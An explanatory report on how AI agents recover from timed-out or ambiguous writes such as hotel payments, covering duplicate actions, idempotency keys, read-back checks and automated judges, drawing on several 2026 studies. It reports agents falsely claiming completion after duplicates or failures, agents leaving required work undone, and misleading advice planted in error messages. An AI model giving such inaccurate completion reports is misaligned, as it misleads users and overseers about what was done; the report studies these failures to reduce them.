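These figures combine three ways of recovering from errors. The simplest, called naive retry, resends a failed call up to three times, whatever the error. It produced duplicates in 512 of 960 trials, or 53%. Because the test imposed this policy, the rate does not measure how often a model would choose to repeat a write. The rate also depends heavily on which jobs were tested. Five jobs had no protection against repeats, and naive retry duplicated writes in all 400 of their trials. In some other jobs a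 repeat did no harm, for example because the database refused to make the same change twice.

Sah and colleagues then repeated the study with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. In normal runs, these succeeded about as often as the Llama models, at 81% and 78%. Under naive retry, where the surrounding software kept resending requests, they still produced duplicates in 66% and 51% of faulted trials. Among trials whose normal run succeeded, only 21% and 22% recovered.

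LIMBO also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and let it decide whether to retry. It duplicated only 14% of writes across lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and interrupted batches. The 14% and 66% are not directly comparable because the jobs and services differ, but the gap is consistent with Li's finding that automatic retries override a model's caution.

The results depended heavily on when the fault occurred. When the connection failed before the request reached the service, the newer models using naive retry recovered 78% of the jobs they could do normally, with no duplicates among those jobs. When the service had acted but the reply was lost, they recovered 21%. Sah and colleagues also interrupted four jobs partway through a multi-step change, such as copying files or moving traffic to a new version of a program. Naive retry recovered none of these jobs and produced duplicates in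 82.5% of trials.

Checking whether an action had already gone through before retrying it helped in some of these cases. On the same four jobs, it raised recovery after a lost acknowledgement from 43% to 75%, although Sah and colleagues added this method after their main comparison. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) also found that checking first significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested, but its evidence is narrower, covering one model and two tasks.

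In a final experiment, Sah and colleagues made all 12 simulated services recognise repeated requests. The newer models then produced no duplicates in 960 trials and recovered 97% of the jobs they could normally do. Most of the remaining failures occurred before the model had called any tool, because the company hosting the model returned an invalid response.

The number of runs makes these percentages look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for Gemini's normal success rate runs from 57% to 99%, because repeating the same 12 jobs thousands of times provides little information about others. Each run also contained only one fault, whereas a real outage can affect several steps of the same job.

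### How wording changes the result

Li tested whether the closing sentence, which asked for every action to happen exactly once, had made the agents unusually careful. Removing it raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults that a query could resolve, and from 58% to 71% under late commits. Under redelivery the rate barely changed, from 74% to 75%, as expected for a fault the agent cannot detect.

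Most of the increase on resolvable faults came from weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. People don't usually tell an assistant to book a hotel room exactly once, so the higher figures probably better reflect how agents respond to ordinary instructions. Li added this experiment after registering the original plan, but it compared the same jobs and faults with and without the sentence, and the two increases are much too large to plausibly be due to chance.

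Tool descriptions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. When Li removed statements about how long each service takes to show new records, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched episodes. Adding a warning that each write was not idempotent did not reduce them. The agents apparently already treated repeating a write as potentially harmful, but needed information about how far to trust a query.

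The label on an identifier can change which key a model uses when it retries a request. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out software task with a valid idempotency key and one extra key. If a model retries with the wrong key, the service may treat the retry as a new request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". With three other phrasings of each kind of label, the totals were 113 of 120 and 27 of 120. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly in all 40 decisions.

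Liu and colleagues also found that when it was unclear how reliable a lookup would be, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" came first in the list of options. They tested only four synthetic tasks and do not claim that either behaviour was better. But the order of the options should not normally affect whether an agent repeats a write.

### When agents do too little

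Wording can also make agents leave work undone. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026), a study from Scale AI, tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on simulated invoices, support tickets and card charges. Each episode began after the first write had timed out. In a third of the episodes, the write had never happened, so the agent had to retry to complete the job.

Under the original instructions, the agents made a valid recovery in 39 of these 576 episodes, or 7%. The instructions called for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge, but it was unclear whether "exactly one" limited the number of attempts or the number of results. Retinraj then added a clarification that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, and a procedure for the agents to follow: check the status, check again if the write is still running, retry with the same key if it is absent, and stop if it has taken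 effect. With both additions, the agents recovered in all 576 episodes.

A follow-up experiment tested the two additions, the definition and the procedure, separately. With neither, the agents recovered in 10 of 288 episodes. With the definition alone they recovered in 276, and with the procedure alone they recovered in all 288. The agents were therefore already able to recover, and explaining what the user meant fixed nearly all of the original failures.

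GPT-6.1 Sol behaved especially oddly in the follow-up. With neither clarification, it averaged one tool call per episode and never sent the missing write. It apparently checked the status, found that nothing had happened, and stopped anyway. A traveller whose agent did this would have no hotel room, even though the agent had the information it needed to book one safely.

Li's results differ greatly from LIMBO's. Li's agents were also told to act exactly once, but they completed 99% of jobs in which a timeout or server error hid the fact that the request had never run. Removing the instruction did not clearly change that rate. An instruction to act once therefore does not always cause omissions, but an ambiguous one can stop an agent from making a necessary retry.

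None of the model runs in Retinraj's study produced a duplicate, but this is not strong evidence that the agents were safe. The agents had the original key, and the simulated services recognised repeats of it even while the first write was still running. In six episodes, GPT-6 Luna tried to resend the write after its latest status check had shown the first one still in progress. The safety software blocked five of these attempts, and the service ignored the sixth as a repeat. When Retinraj replayed the six attempts on a service with weaker key handling and without the blocking software, all six produced duplicates.

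In some error messages, Retinraj also included misleading advice, such as an instruction to send the invoice elsewhere. GPT-6 Luna never followed the advice, but under the original wording its valid recoveries fell from nine of 72 episodes to one. With the definition added, they fell from 70 to 62. The episodes reused a small set of tasks and message templates, so the drop may not generalize. If it does, a strange error message could cause an omission even when the agent ignores the advice in it.

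### Evidence from web pages and real purchases

No experiment described so far measures how often agents duplicate actions on ordinary web pages. LIMBO and UndoBench count duplicates, but their agents use tool calls, and the browser tests described earlier mainly measure whether agents complete tasks. Browser agents could duplicate actions more or less often than agents using tool calls. They may misread a page or click twice, but they may also see a receipt, an order history or a warning that the traveller already has a booking for that night.

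The experiments also don't show how often agents make duplicate purchases in real use. LIMBO's rates depend on Li's choice of services, only a few of which accept idempotency keys, and on the faults Li inserted. A shop with reliable connections and good protection against repeats could have a very low rate of duplicate purchases, even if its customers used the agents that did worst in these tests.

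QAwerk, a company that tests online shops, has tested more than 300 client projects. Its founder, Konstantin Klyagin, told Search Engine Journal that he had not seen a verified case of an agent causing a client's checkout to fail in live use. He does expect problems when software retries a timed-out request and the shop's system cannot safely handle the repeat. He also expects some refunds to go through before the agent receives the updated order status.

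Klyagin's account is only weak evidence that duplicates are rare. He was asked about failed checkouts, and a duplicate purchase can look like two successful ones. The shop may see two valid orders, and the agent may tell the buyer that the purchase succeeded, as LIMBO's agents usually did after a duplicate. Unless the buyer notices the extra charge and someone traces it to the agent, the case may never reach a testing company.

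## Ambiguous completion: what an agent can establish and what it should report

When a payment request gets no reply, the agent has to decide whether to send it again and what to tell the traveller. Both decisions depend on what it can find out about the first request. Sometimes the agent can tell whether that request went through by checking the hotel's booking list once, but for some requests no check will show this.

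### Outcomes that look the same

Li distinguishes five hidden states of a write. An absent write never ran, a committed one took effect, and a late one is still in progress. A partial write changed only some of the records in a batch, and a duplicated one took effect more than once. These states are hidden because the agent sees only the response and the answers to its queries.

After a timeout, the absent, committed and late states look the same to the agent until the write's effect becomes visible. The agent therefore can't apply one rule to lost requests and another to late ones. It can only gather more evidence or choose an action that is safe in all three states.

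More evidence sometimes lets the agent tell these cases apart. If the hotel has already made the booking and its list is up to date, one query can distinguish "committed" from "absent". If new bookings take three minutes to appear, the agent has to wait that long before querying. A late request is harder to identify because there is nothing to see until it runs, and the agent doesn't know when that will be.

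### Why checking is not enough

Li proves that an agent relying only on checks cannot guarantee exactly one booking when requests can be late. The proof compares two possible worlds in which a hotel payment times out at noon. In the first, the request never runs, and in the second, it runs at 12:30. Suppose that in the first world the agent always gets the room booked within ten minutes of the timeout.

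1. In the first world, the only way to get the room is to pay again, so the agent pays again by 12:10.
2. In the second world, the booking list is also empty until 12:30, and every query before then returns the same answer as in the first world.
3. The agent's choices depend only on what it observes, so in the second world it also pays again by 12:10.
4. At 12:30 the original payment goes through, and the traveller has two rooms.

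Let *T* be the time within which the agent always finishes the job if the request was lost, and λ the time a new record takes to appear in a query. By Li's proposition, the agent will certainly create a duplicate if the original request runs more than *T* + λ after the timeout. If *T* is ten minutes and λ is three, that means a delay of more than thirteen minutes. But the same reasoning already applies to delays of more than seven minutes, because a booking made at 12:08 would not appear until 12:11, after the agent had paid again.

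Retrying only some of the time doesn't avoid the problem. If an agent repairs 60% of lost requests within ten minutes, it also duplicates 60% of the requests that are late enough to look lost, because it can't tell the two apart.

The proof assumes that the write is not idempotent, that the service doesn't accept an idempotency key, and that the agent knows no upper limit on how long a request can stay in progress. It also assumes that queries reveal only completed effects. If the hotel's website listed payments still being processed, the agent could tell the two worlds apart. If the agent knew the limit, it could wait until both the limit and the display delay had passed, then check. Few services publish such a limit, and none in LIMBO do. A key removes the dilemma because the service ignores whichever copy arrives second.

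The proof doesn't address how common long delays are. If a hotel finishes nearly every payment within a minute, an agent that waits five minutes before checking will rarely book two rooms, although it can't guarantee that it never will. The proof also doesn't rule out an agent that sometimes leaves the job unfinished, such as one that never retries.

### Read-back with three answers

A read-back, a query made after a write to see whether it took effect, should return present, absent or unknown. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* uses a check of this kind and requires it to cover everything the task asked for. For an invoice, the check confirms that the record exists and has the right invoice number and amount. A check for existence alone would accept a half-written invoice. For a hotel booking, the agent should check the name, dates, room type and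 price, or it might mistake last month's stay for the new booking.

"Absent" is the answer most likely to mislead. A booking list can be empty because nothing happened, because the booking hasn't appeared yet, or because the payment is still processing. The agent may also be looking in the wrong place, such as the traveller's account when it booked as a guest.

Delays in displaying completed writes are enough to cause many duplicates. Li examined 947 LIMBO episodes in which the acknowledgement was lost and the agent checked before any retry. Agents duplicated the write in 13.4% of episodes where the query result could be out of date, and in 0.8% where it was always current.

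Zhu and colleagues treat a query's authority and its finality as separate properties. A query can return the correct current number of bookings while an earlier request could still add one. An agent that gets an empty list should therefore report "absent" only if the list is current and covers the right account, and no earlier request can still run. Otherwise it should report "unknown".

If the effect is present, the agent should not send the request again. If the effect is absent in this strict sense, a retry is safe. If the agent can't tell, it can check again later, ask someone or report the uncertainty. If the agent or its software has already sent more than one request, finding one booking doesn't rule out a second.

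### Tests of checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues built the three-way check into a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits briefly and runs the check. It reports success if the effect is present and resends the request with the same key if the effect is absent. If the answer is unknown, it waits and checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

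They tested the wrapper on Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 runs of two simulated jobs. One job was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, where 35% of calls timed out after the service had received them, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% for the customer job and from 76% to 20% for the invoice job. Completion of the customer job rose from 64% to 100%. Duplicates fell at every fault level in both jobs, although two of the six reductions narrowly missed statistical significance.

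This comparison may overstate the wrapper's benefit in practice, because the baseline prompt instructed the model to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Without those instructions, a model might not have retried blindly.

Li tested a similar wrapper on four models that were free to check for themselves. The table shows exactly-once success across runs with faults, and the effect of adding five sentences of advice to the prompt. The advice told the model to check before repeating an action and to report as uncertain anything it couldn't confirm.

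| Model | No help | With advice | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 77% | 73% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 67% | 62% |

The stronger models already checked before retrying, so neither the advice nor the wrapper helped them much. The advice helped the weakest model more than the wrapper did.

In a further test of the customer job at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues separated the effect of checking from that of retrying. Blind retrying completed about 58% of jobs and produced duplicates in 42%. The full wrapper completed 72%, with duplicates in 28%. A version that checked but never retried completed 80%, with duplicates in 20%. The researchers describe the last two results as comparable, so most of the benefit came from checking. A retry can fix a real failure, but it also exposes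 the job to new faults.

When the wrapper runs out of attempts, it returns a failure even if the last check came back "unknown", without reporting the uncertainty to the model. A traveller who hears that her booking failed will reasonably make another one herself.

A check can also make the agent too confident. The frontier models in LIMBO duplicated unprotected writes less often when they had no way to check, because they asked the simulated operator in 87% of those episodes. The comparison is narrow, because posts to X were the only LIMBO writes that the models could not check.

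Another of Li's experiments supports the same conclusion. It added a protective layer, with a notice to the model that any identical retry would be checked before it went through. When requests were late, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's check was no better than the model's own at detecting requests still in progress.

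### When to retry, stop or ask

If the agent can't establish what happened, it has to weigh the risk of duplicating the action against the risk of omitting it. Let *q* be the probability that the first attempt took effect or still will, *D* the loss from a duplicate, and *M* the loss from an omission.

Retrying causes a duplicate with probability *q*, so its expected cost is *q* × *D*. Stopping causes an omission with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *M*. Retrying is cheaper when

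*q* × *D* < (1 − *q*) × *M*, or *q* < *M*/(*M* + *D*).

Suppose a second room would cost the traveller $200 because the rate is non-refundable, while missing out on the room would cost her $20 because another hotel is slightly more expensive. The threshold is 20/220, or about 9%, so the agent should pay again only if it is at least 91% sure that the first payment has not gone through and never will. If a second room would instead cost her a $20 cancellation fee, and missing the last affordable room in town would cost her $200, the threshold rises to 91%.

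The possibility that the retry fails doesn't change the threshold if the retry's chance of success, *s*, is the same whether or not the first attempt went through. The expected duplicates it causes and the expected omissions it repairs are then both multiplied by *s*. But if the retry also times out, the agent has two payments with unknown outcomes instead of one.

Checking is useful because it changes *q*. Suppose that of every 100 payments that time out at this hotel, 50 never run, 40 have already gone through and 10 are still in progress. Right after a timeout, *q* is 50%. If an up-to-date booking list is empty, the agent can rule out the 40 completed payments. That leaves 10 late payments among the remaining 60, so *q* falls to 17%. This is still above 9%, so the agent should not yet pay again. Once enough time has passed for nine of the 10 late payments to appear, an empty list lowers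 *q* to 1 in 51, or 2%, and retrying becomes the better choice.

An agent working on someone else's website rarely knows these shares, although the hotel or its payment company could work them out from their own logs. LIMBO can't be used to estimate them, because Li chose how often each fault occurred. A rough estimate may still be enough when one mistake costs much more than the other. With a threshold of 9%, an agent that could only place *q* between 20% and 60% would still know not to retry.

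The agent can also ask a person. Suppose asking costs *A* in time and delay, and the person can find out what happened. Asking is then the cheapest option if *A* is below both *q* × *D* and (1 − *q*) × *M*. If *A* is $3 in the hotel case, the agent should retry when *q* is below 1.5%, stop when it is above 85% and ask in between. Asking is never worth more than *D* × *M*/(*D* + *M*), which is about $18 here. For a $1 song that the buyer hardly needs, that limit is below $1, so interrupting her would cost more than either mistake.

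In practice, the person may not know the answer. Unlike LIMBO's operator, a hotel receptionist may be looking at the same delayed booking list as the agent. The person may also not reply. When Li made the operator unresponsive, the duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered, so the agents didn't retry more when they got no reply.

Zhu and colleagues use a stricter rule. Their recovery software blocks a retry if it could create a prohibited duplicate in any situation that fits the evidence, however unlikely. It uses probabilities only to choose among the remaining actions. This rule suits actions whose harm is hard to measure in money, such as sending a customer a second legal notice. For a hotel booking, the rule could leave a traveller without a room because of a remote chance of paying twice.

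### False reports of completion

Agents often report success when they should report uncertainty. In LIMBO, they claimed completion in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Each job ended with a structured report with a status ("completed", "partial" or "failed"), a short summary and a list of operations whose outcome the agent was unsure about. In 80% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent chose "completed" and left that list empty.

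Even a final check may not prevent this. In the LinkedIn run described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 listed the account's posts once more after its second attempt and still reported the job as complete. A report that was true when the agent wrote it becomes false if a delayed request goes through after the agent has finished.

Agents also report success when a required action never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. For example, an airline agent told the customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund. Agents claimed completion in 45% of failed airline tasks and nearly half of failed retail tasks. They made 616 false claims of success but succeeded in 8,146 conversations, so most claims of success were still true.

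The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tended to use this reasoning to explain why the action should have worked rather than to check whether it had.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. An independent check may reduce false claims, but Advani had only one such set of tasks and cannot rule out other explanations.

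### Evidence in a browser

A browser agent usually has to rely on what websites display to judge whether an action was completed. A hotel booking can leave four kinds of evidence, listed here from the weakest to the strongest sign that the traveller has paid exactly once.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success page | The site accepted the form | A later failure, or a second booking |
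| Confirmation number | The hotel created a record that someone can look up | A second booking, which would have its own number |
| Order history | How many bookings the account has | Very recent bookings, guest bookings and bookings on other sites |
| Bank record | How many charges reached the card, from any seller | Recent charges, and whether a room exists |

The order is different for the question of whether the room is booked. A freshly loaded order history is the best evidence, followed by the confirmation number and the success page, while a bank record shows only that money moved. Hotels also often place a temporary hold on a card before charging it, so two bank entries can belong to one booking.

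An agent that has a confirmation number and finds exactly one matching booking in the order history has good evidence that it booked the hotel only once. This evidence is usually enough if the agent sent only one payment request and received a normal reply. If an earlier attempt timed out, a second booking may still appear later, so the bank record is worth checking after a day or two.

### Automatic judges

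Companies and researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Such a judge could in principle catch false reports before they reach the traveller, but most judges tested so far have been unreliable.

Advani asked five judge models to tell false successes from real ones in the customer-service conversations. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

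A simple program that learned which words accompany false claims scored 0.83 on new tasks. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. The program looks for suspicious wording and doesn't check the booking, so it is better for choosing which cases to review than for deciding whether to pay again.

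These agents used tool calls. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 attempts at web tasks. For every judge, at least 30% of the attempts it accepted as successful had failed. The judges were also asked to flag unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't requested. Experts agreed with only about 7% of the flags raised by one judge, based on GPT-4o mini. The judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are an early baseline.

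Newer judges are much better at rejecting failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing judges with its own, the Universal Verifier, on two sets of human-labelled attempts.

| Judge | Failures accepted as successes, first set (140 attempts) | Failures accepted as successes, second set (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% | 60% |
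| WebJudge | 22% | 40% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 8% |

The Universal Verifier writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. A separate step looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an unwanted warranty. When Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges on the same underlying model, GPT-5.2, those judges mistook fewer failures for successes but rejected more real successes. Their overall agreement with people improved only modestly.

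The Universal Verifier rejects about a third of real successes (32% and 31% in the two sets). That may be acceptable when a company is testing an agent, but it could be dangerous during a live purchase, because software that retried every rejected booking would duplicate some successful ones. After a negative verdict, the software should therefore check again whether the booking went through before making another payment.

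People also miss failures in screenshots. In the second set, human reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The reviewers and the judges worked from the same record of what the agent saw and did. A second booking that a hotel makes after the agent closes the page won't appear in any screenshot, so a low error rate in this comparison doesn't show that a judge can detect duplicates.

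*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges sometimes accept a screen that merely resembles the right one, or overlook an unfinished part of the task. They also sometimes reject real successes when a change leaves no visible trace, or when the record doesn't visually confirm an irreversible action such as posting or deleting. An agent can make later review easier by opening the order history or Sent folder before it finishes, so that its record includes the result.

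### Certifying completion

Zhu and colleagues designed recovery software that certifies a task as complete only when the evidence rules out every other possibility. The software starts with a list of situations the task could be in and removes each one that conflicts with a new observation. It certifies completion if, in every remaining situation, the goal is met and would stay met after any request already in progress finishes. A task can therefore be complete but uncertified because the available evidence still allows another explanation.

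They tested whether this helps language models by running two small ones, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated recovery cases each. Each model ran every case twice, once with the evidence alone and once with the evidence plus a next action recommended by a planning program, which gave 58 pairs of runs. In both runs, the software checked every proposed action and blocked unsafe ones.

| Result | Evidence alone | With recommendations |
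|---|---|---|
| Certified complete | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Goal actually met | 15 of 58 | 33 of 58 |
| Handed to a person | 0 of 58 | 4 of 58 |
| False claims of completion | 218 of 399 proposals | 76 of 272 proposals |

The share of proposals that falsely claimed completion fell from 55% to 28%. A model could make several such claims in one run, so these figures don't show how many runs contained a false claim. The software did not certify these unsupported claims, so they didn't become final results.

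Zhu and colleagues gave the planning program a list of the ways each simulated service could behave, including how future attempts might turn out. An agent using a hotel's website would lack this information. If the real outcome were missing from such a list, the software could certify something false. Elaborate planning may also have been unnecessary. In a separate comparison of 37 cases without language models, simple fixed rules and the planning program each certified 28. The small models may have benefited mainly from being given a sensible next step.

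### What the report should contain

An agent's final report needs at least three statuses: done, not done and unknown. "Done" should mean that the agent has confirmed the required effect and has no reason to expect a duplicate. "Not done" should mean that the effect is absent and that no earlier request can still produce it. Everything else is "unknown", including a payment that timed out and doesn't yet appear in the booking list.

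LIMBO's "failed" status doesn't distinguish "not done" from "unknown". The traveller can safely book again after "not done" but should check first after "unknown".

The agent should give a status for each effect, because a single job can contain all three statuses. For example, it may have booked the hotel, found that the restaurant was full and lost contact with the airport shuttle's website during payment. It should also state how many copies of each effect it found. If it finds two hotel bookings, reporting only "done" would correctly tell the traveller that the room is booked but would hide an extra charge that they may still be able to cancel.

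An "unknown" status is useful only if it helps someone resolve the case. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff identify the requests the agent sent, the effects it has confirmed, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the actions still allowed. For the hotel, the report might read:

"I don't know whether the room is booked. I submitted one payment of $200 at 14:02 and received no reply. The hotel's booking list was empty at 14:05 and 14:20, but the payment may still go through. I have not tried again. I suggest checking with the hotel before booking another room. If a booking appears, you can cancel it for free until 18:00 tomorrow."

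## Making a repeated request harmless

An agent that can't tell whether a hotel payment went through can safely send it again if the hotel treats both requests as one. The usual method is an idempotency key, which the agent's software attaches to the payment and every repeat of it.

### From the first request to a replay

Suppose the agent is about to pay $200 for a room on Friday.

1. The harness creates a key for this booking, such as a long random string.
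2. It saves the key and the complete request to disk before sending anything.
3. It sends the payment with the key attached.
4. The hotel's server looks for the key in its records and finds nothing, so it makes the booking and stores the confirmation number with the key.
5. The reply gets lost. After a timeout, the harness sends the same request with the same key.
6. The server finds the key and returns the stored confirmation number without making a second booking.

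Step 2 solves the crash problem described earlier. If the harness restarts and sends the payment again, the second payment includes the saved key, so the hotel recognises it as a repeat.

A key should identify one intended action, however many requests the agent needs to carry it out. An agent that tries five times to book one room should use the same key each time. An agent booking identical rooms for two colleagues needs two keys, or the hotel will treat the second booking as a repeat of the first.

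Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide from a payment company, suggests either generating a random key or deriving one from something that already has an identifier, such as a shopping cart. Software can recompute a derived key after a crash, but each purchase needs its own key. In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 built the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" from a product, its version and a social network. This works for a single announcement, but reusing the key would block a second post about the same version if the company later wanted one.

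### Why one key is enough

Li proves that if the agent keeps resending a request with the same key until the service acknowledges it, the effect happens exactly once in all five hidden states described earlier. Checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one booking when a request may still be in progress.

The original request, any copy made by the network and all of the agent's retries have the same key, and the service acts on each key at most once, so there can't be two bookings. The agent keeps retrying until it receives an acknowledgement, which ensures at least one booking. In the earlier example of a payment that times out at noon and runs at 12:30, a retry at 12:10 makes the booking. The original request has no effect when it runs because its key has already been used.

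The proof requires the service to carry out the request under each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. It also assumes that the first attempt has a key, that the service keeps that key for as long as a copy of the request could arrive, and that a reply eventually gets through, so a key won't get the traveller a room if the hotel's system is down all weekend.

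Real services can meet these conditions only in part. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, v1 of its interface stores the first response, even if it was a 500 error, and returns it to every retry with the same key. The customer won't pay twice, but the agent may never get an acknowledgement. The original operation may still have had side effects, so Stripe advises looking up the payment and checking later notifications before starting another payment. In v2, described in Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the interface tries to complete failed work when it receives the same key again.

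### How keys fail

Services keep keys for a limited time. Stripe v1 keeps them for at least 24 hours, Lead Bank for 48 hours and Stripe v2 for 30 days. Suppose a payment times out at 18:00 on Friday and the agent waits for the traveller's instructions until 08:00 on Monday, 62 hours later. A repeat with the same key would be safe under the 30-day rule but could create a second charge under the other two. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises v1 users to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one. A harness should therefore save the time of the first request along with the key.

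A retry can also fail because its contents have changed, for example when the model rewords a message. Stripe returns an error if the details don't match those first sent with the key. An agent that responds by creating a new key loses its protection against duplicates. The harness should resend the saved request instead of asking the model to write it again. If the traveller now wants Saturday instead of Friday, the agent needs a new key, but it must first confirm that the Friday payment didn't succeed and isn't still running.

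The same error code can mean different things in different payment interfaces. At Stripe, a 409 error can mean that another request with the same key is still running, so the agent should wait and retry with that key. In Payfacto's *API 2.0*, a 409 means that the key was reused with different request details, and a 429 means that the first request is still running. An agent that took Stripe's 409 to mean that the key was used up, and retried with a new one, could pay twice.

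Keys also fail when the wrong layer of software creates them. Stripe's libraries can generate a key for their own automatic retries, but an application that makes a separate call has to supply the earlier key itself. In the example from the section on retries, three layers with three attempts each could send 27 payment requests. The number of rooms they could book depends on when the software creates a new key:

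| When the software creates a new key | Different keys | Possible bill |
|---|---|---|
| For every request | 27 | $5,400 |
| For every call to the library | 9 | $1,800 |
| For every payment the model attempts | 3 | $600 |
| Once for the intended booking | 1 | $200 |

Adding a key to the retry doesn't help if the first attempt had none. The service can't connect the two requests, so it treats the retry as a new purchase.

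The service can also mishandle a key. If the hotel's server charges the card and crashes before recording the key, a retry looks new and leads to a second charge. If it records the key first and crashes before charging, it may reject the retry as a duplicate even though the card was never charged. A server can avoid both errors by saving the booking and the key in one database transaction, so that neither can exist without the other. It can't include a charge made by another company in that transaction, so it needs to send its own key with the request to that company.

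Under Payfacto's rules, if a client repeats a key that has no recorded response, the service returns a 500 error and the client is supposed to retry with a new key. This retry could charge the customer twice unless Payfacto has already confirmed that the first payment did not go through.

### When a retry is justified

RetryBench, the test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, uses a simple rule for judging retries. A retry is justified if at least one of these is true:

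- The service guarantees that repeating this operation with this key cannot create another effect.
- In every situation consistent with the evidence, the original request has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later.

An agent with a valid key can therefore retry without checking what happened to the first request. Without a key, it needs proof that the first request failed before it retries. In RetryBench, "not found" can mean that the request failed, is still running, or succeeded but the result isn't visible yet. Retrying without a key creates a duplicate in the last two cases. Liu and colleagues count such a retry as unjustified in all three, so a model gets no credit for correctly guessing that the request failed.

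The rule is easy to follow when the correct key is known, but a misleading label can still cause mistakes. In the labelling test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key 39 times in 40, but only 10 times in 40 when the label suggested that an extra, invalid key was meant for recovery. In the 30 failures, it retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the job unresolved 19 times, even though it was told in the prompt which key was the original and that a different one gave no protection.

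A warning helped only partly. With the label "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna never used the invalid key but left the job unresolved in 18 of 40 decisions. Liu and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off and gave them a single decision, so an agent that can reason longer might do better. Either way, a harness can avoid the problem by handling keys itself so that the model never has to choose one.

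### Giving every write a key

In LIMBO's original services, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Li created a second version in which all eleven accept one, added an explanation to each tool's description, and changed nothing else. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The table shows the results by fault. The last column gives the results after adding a "guard", a layer of software between the model and its tools that attaches keys automatically.

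| Fault | Original services | Keys on every write | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Interrupted batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Idempotency keys made the largest difference for late commits and redelivery, where checking whether the action already went through helps least. When a request is redelivered, the agent sees no error, so only a key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate.

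The models attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults. All the remaining duplicates involved a key that was missing from the first attempt or changed on the retry. In the late-commit runs with keys available, agents retried with the original key 432 times without creating a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. Two more retries used a new key, made for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and override any other key the model supplies on a retry.

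The services in this experiment handled keys correctly by design, so the results show how much working keys can help, but not how often a real service loses a key or stores it separately from the charge.

Besides attaching keys, the guard repeats its check after the service's usual display delay, blocks retries it can't verify, and tells the model when an outcome is unknown. On the original services, it raised the exactly-once success rate of the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, from 59% to 76%. The rates for the three stronger models changed by no more than three percentage points, because those models already did their own checks and most services still didn't accept keys.

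The guard's assurance that any retry would be checked also had the unwanted effect of making GPT-6 Sol ask the operator for help less often, as described in the previous section. Instead, the model checked and retried in 88% of late-commit runs, up from 59% without the guard. Li recommends that such software either attach keys without comment or report that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

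Even an idealised guard could not fully replace keys at the service. Li tested one that tracked every request still in progress and blocked any retry that would create a duplicate. On the original services, it reached 87% exactly-once success. Of the 105 runs that still contained a duplicate, 95% involved redelivery of a write that didn't accept a key.

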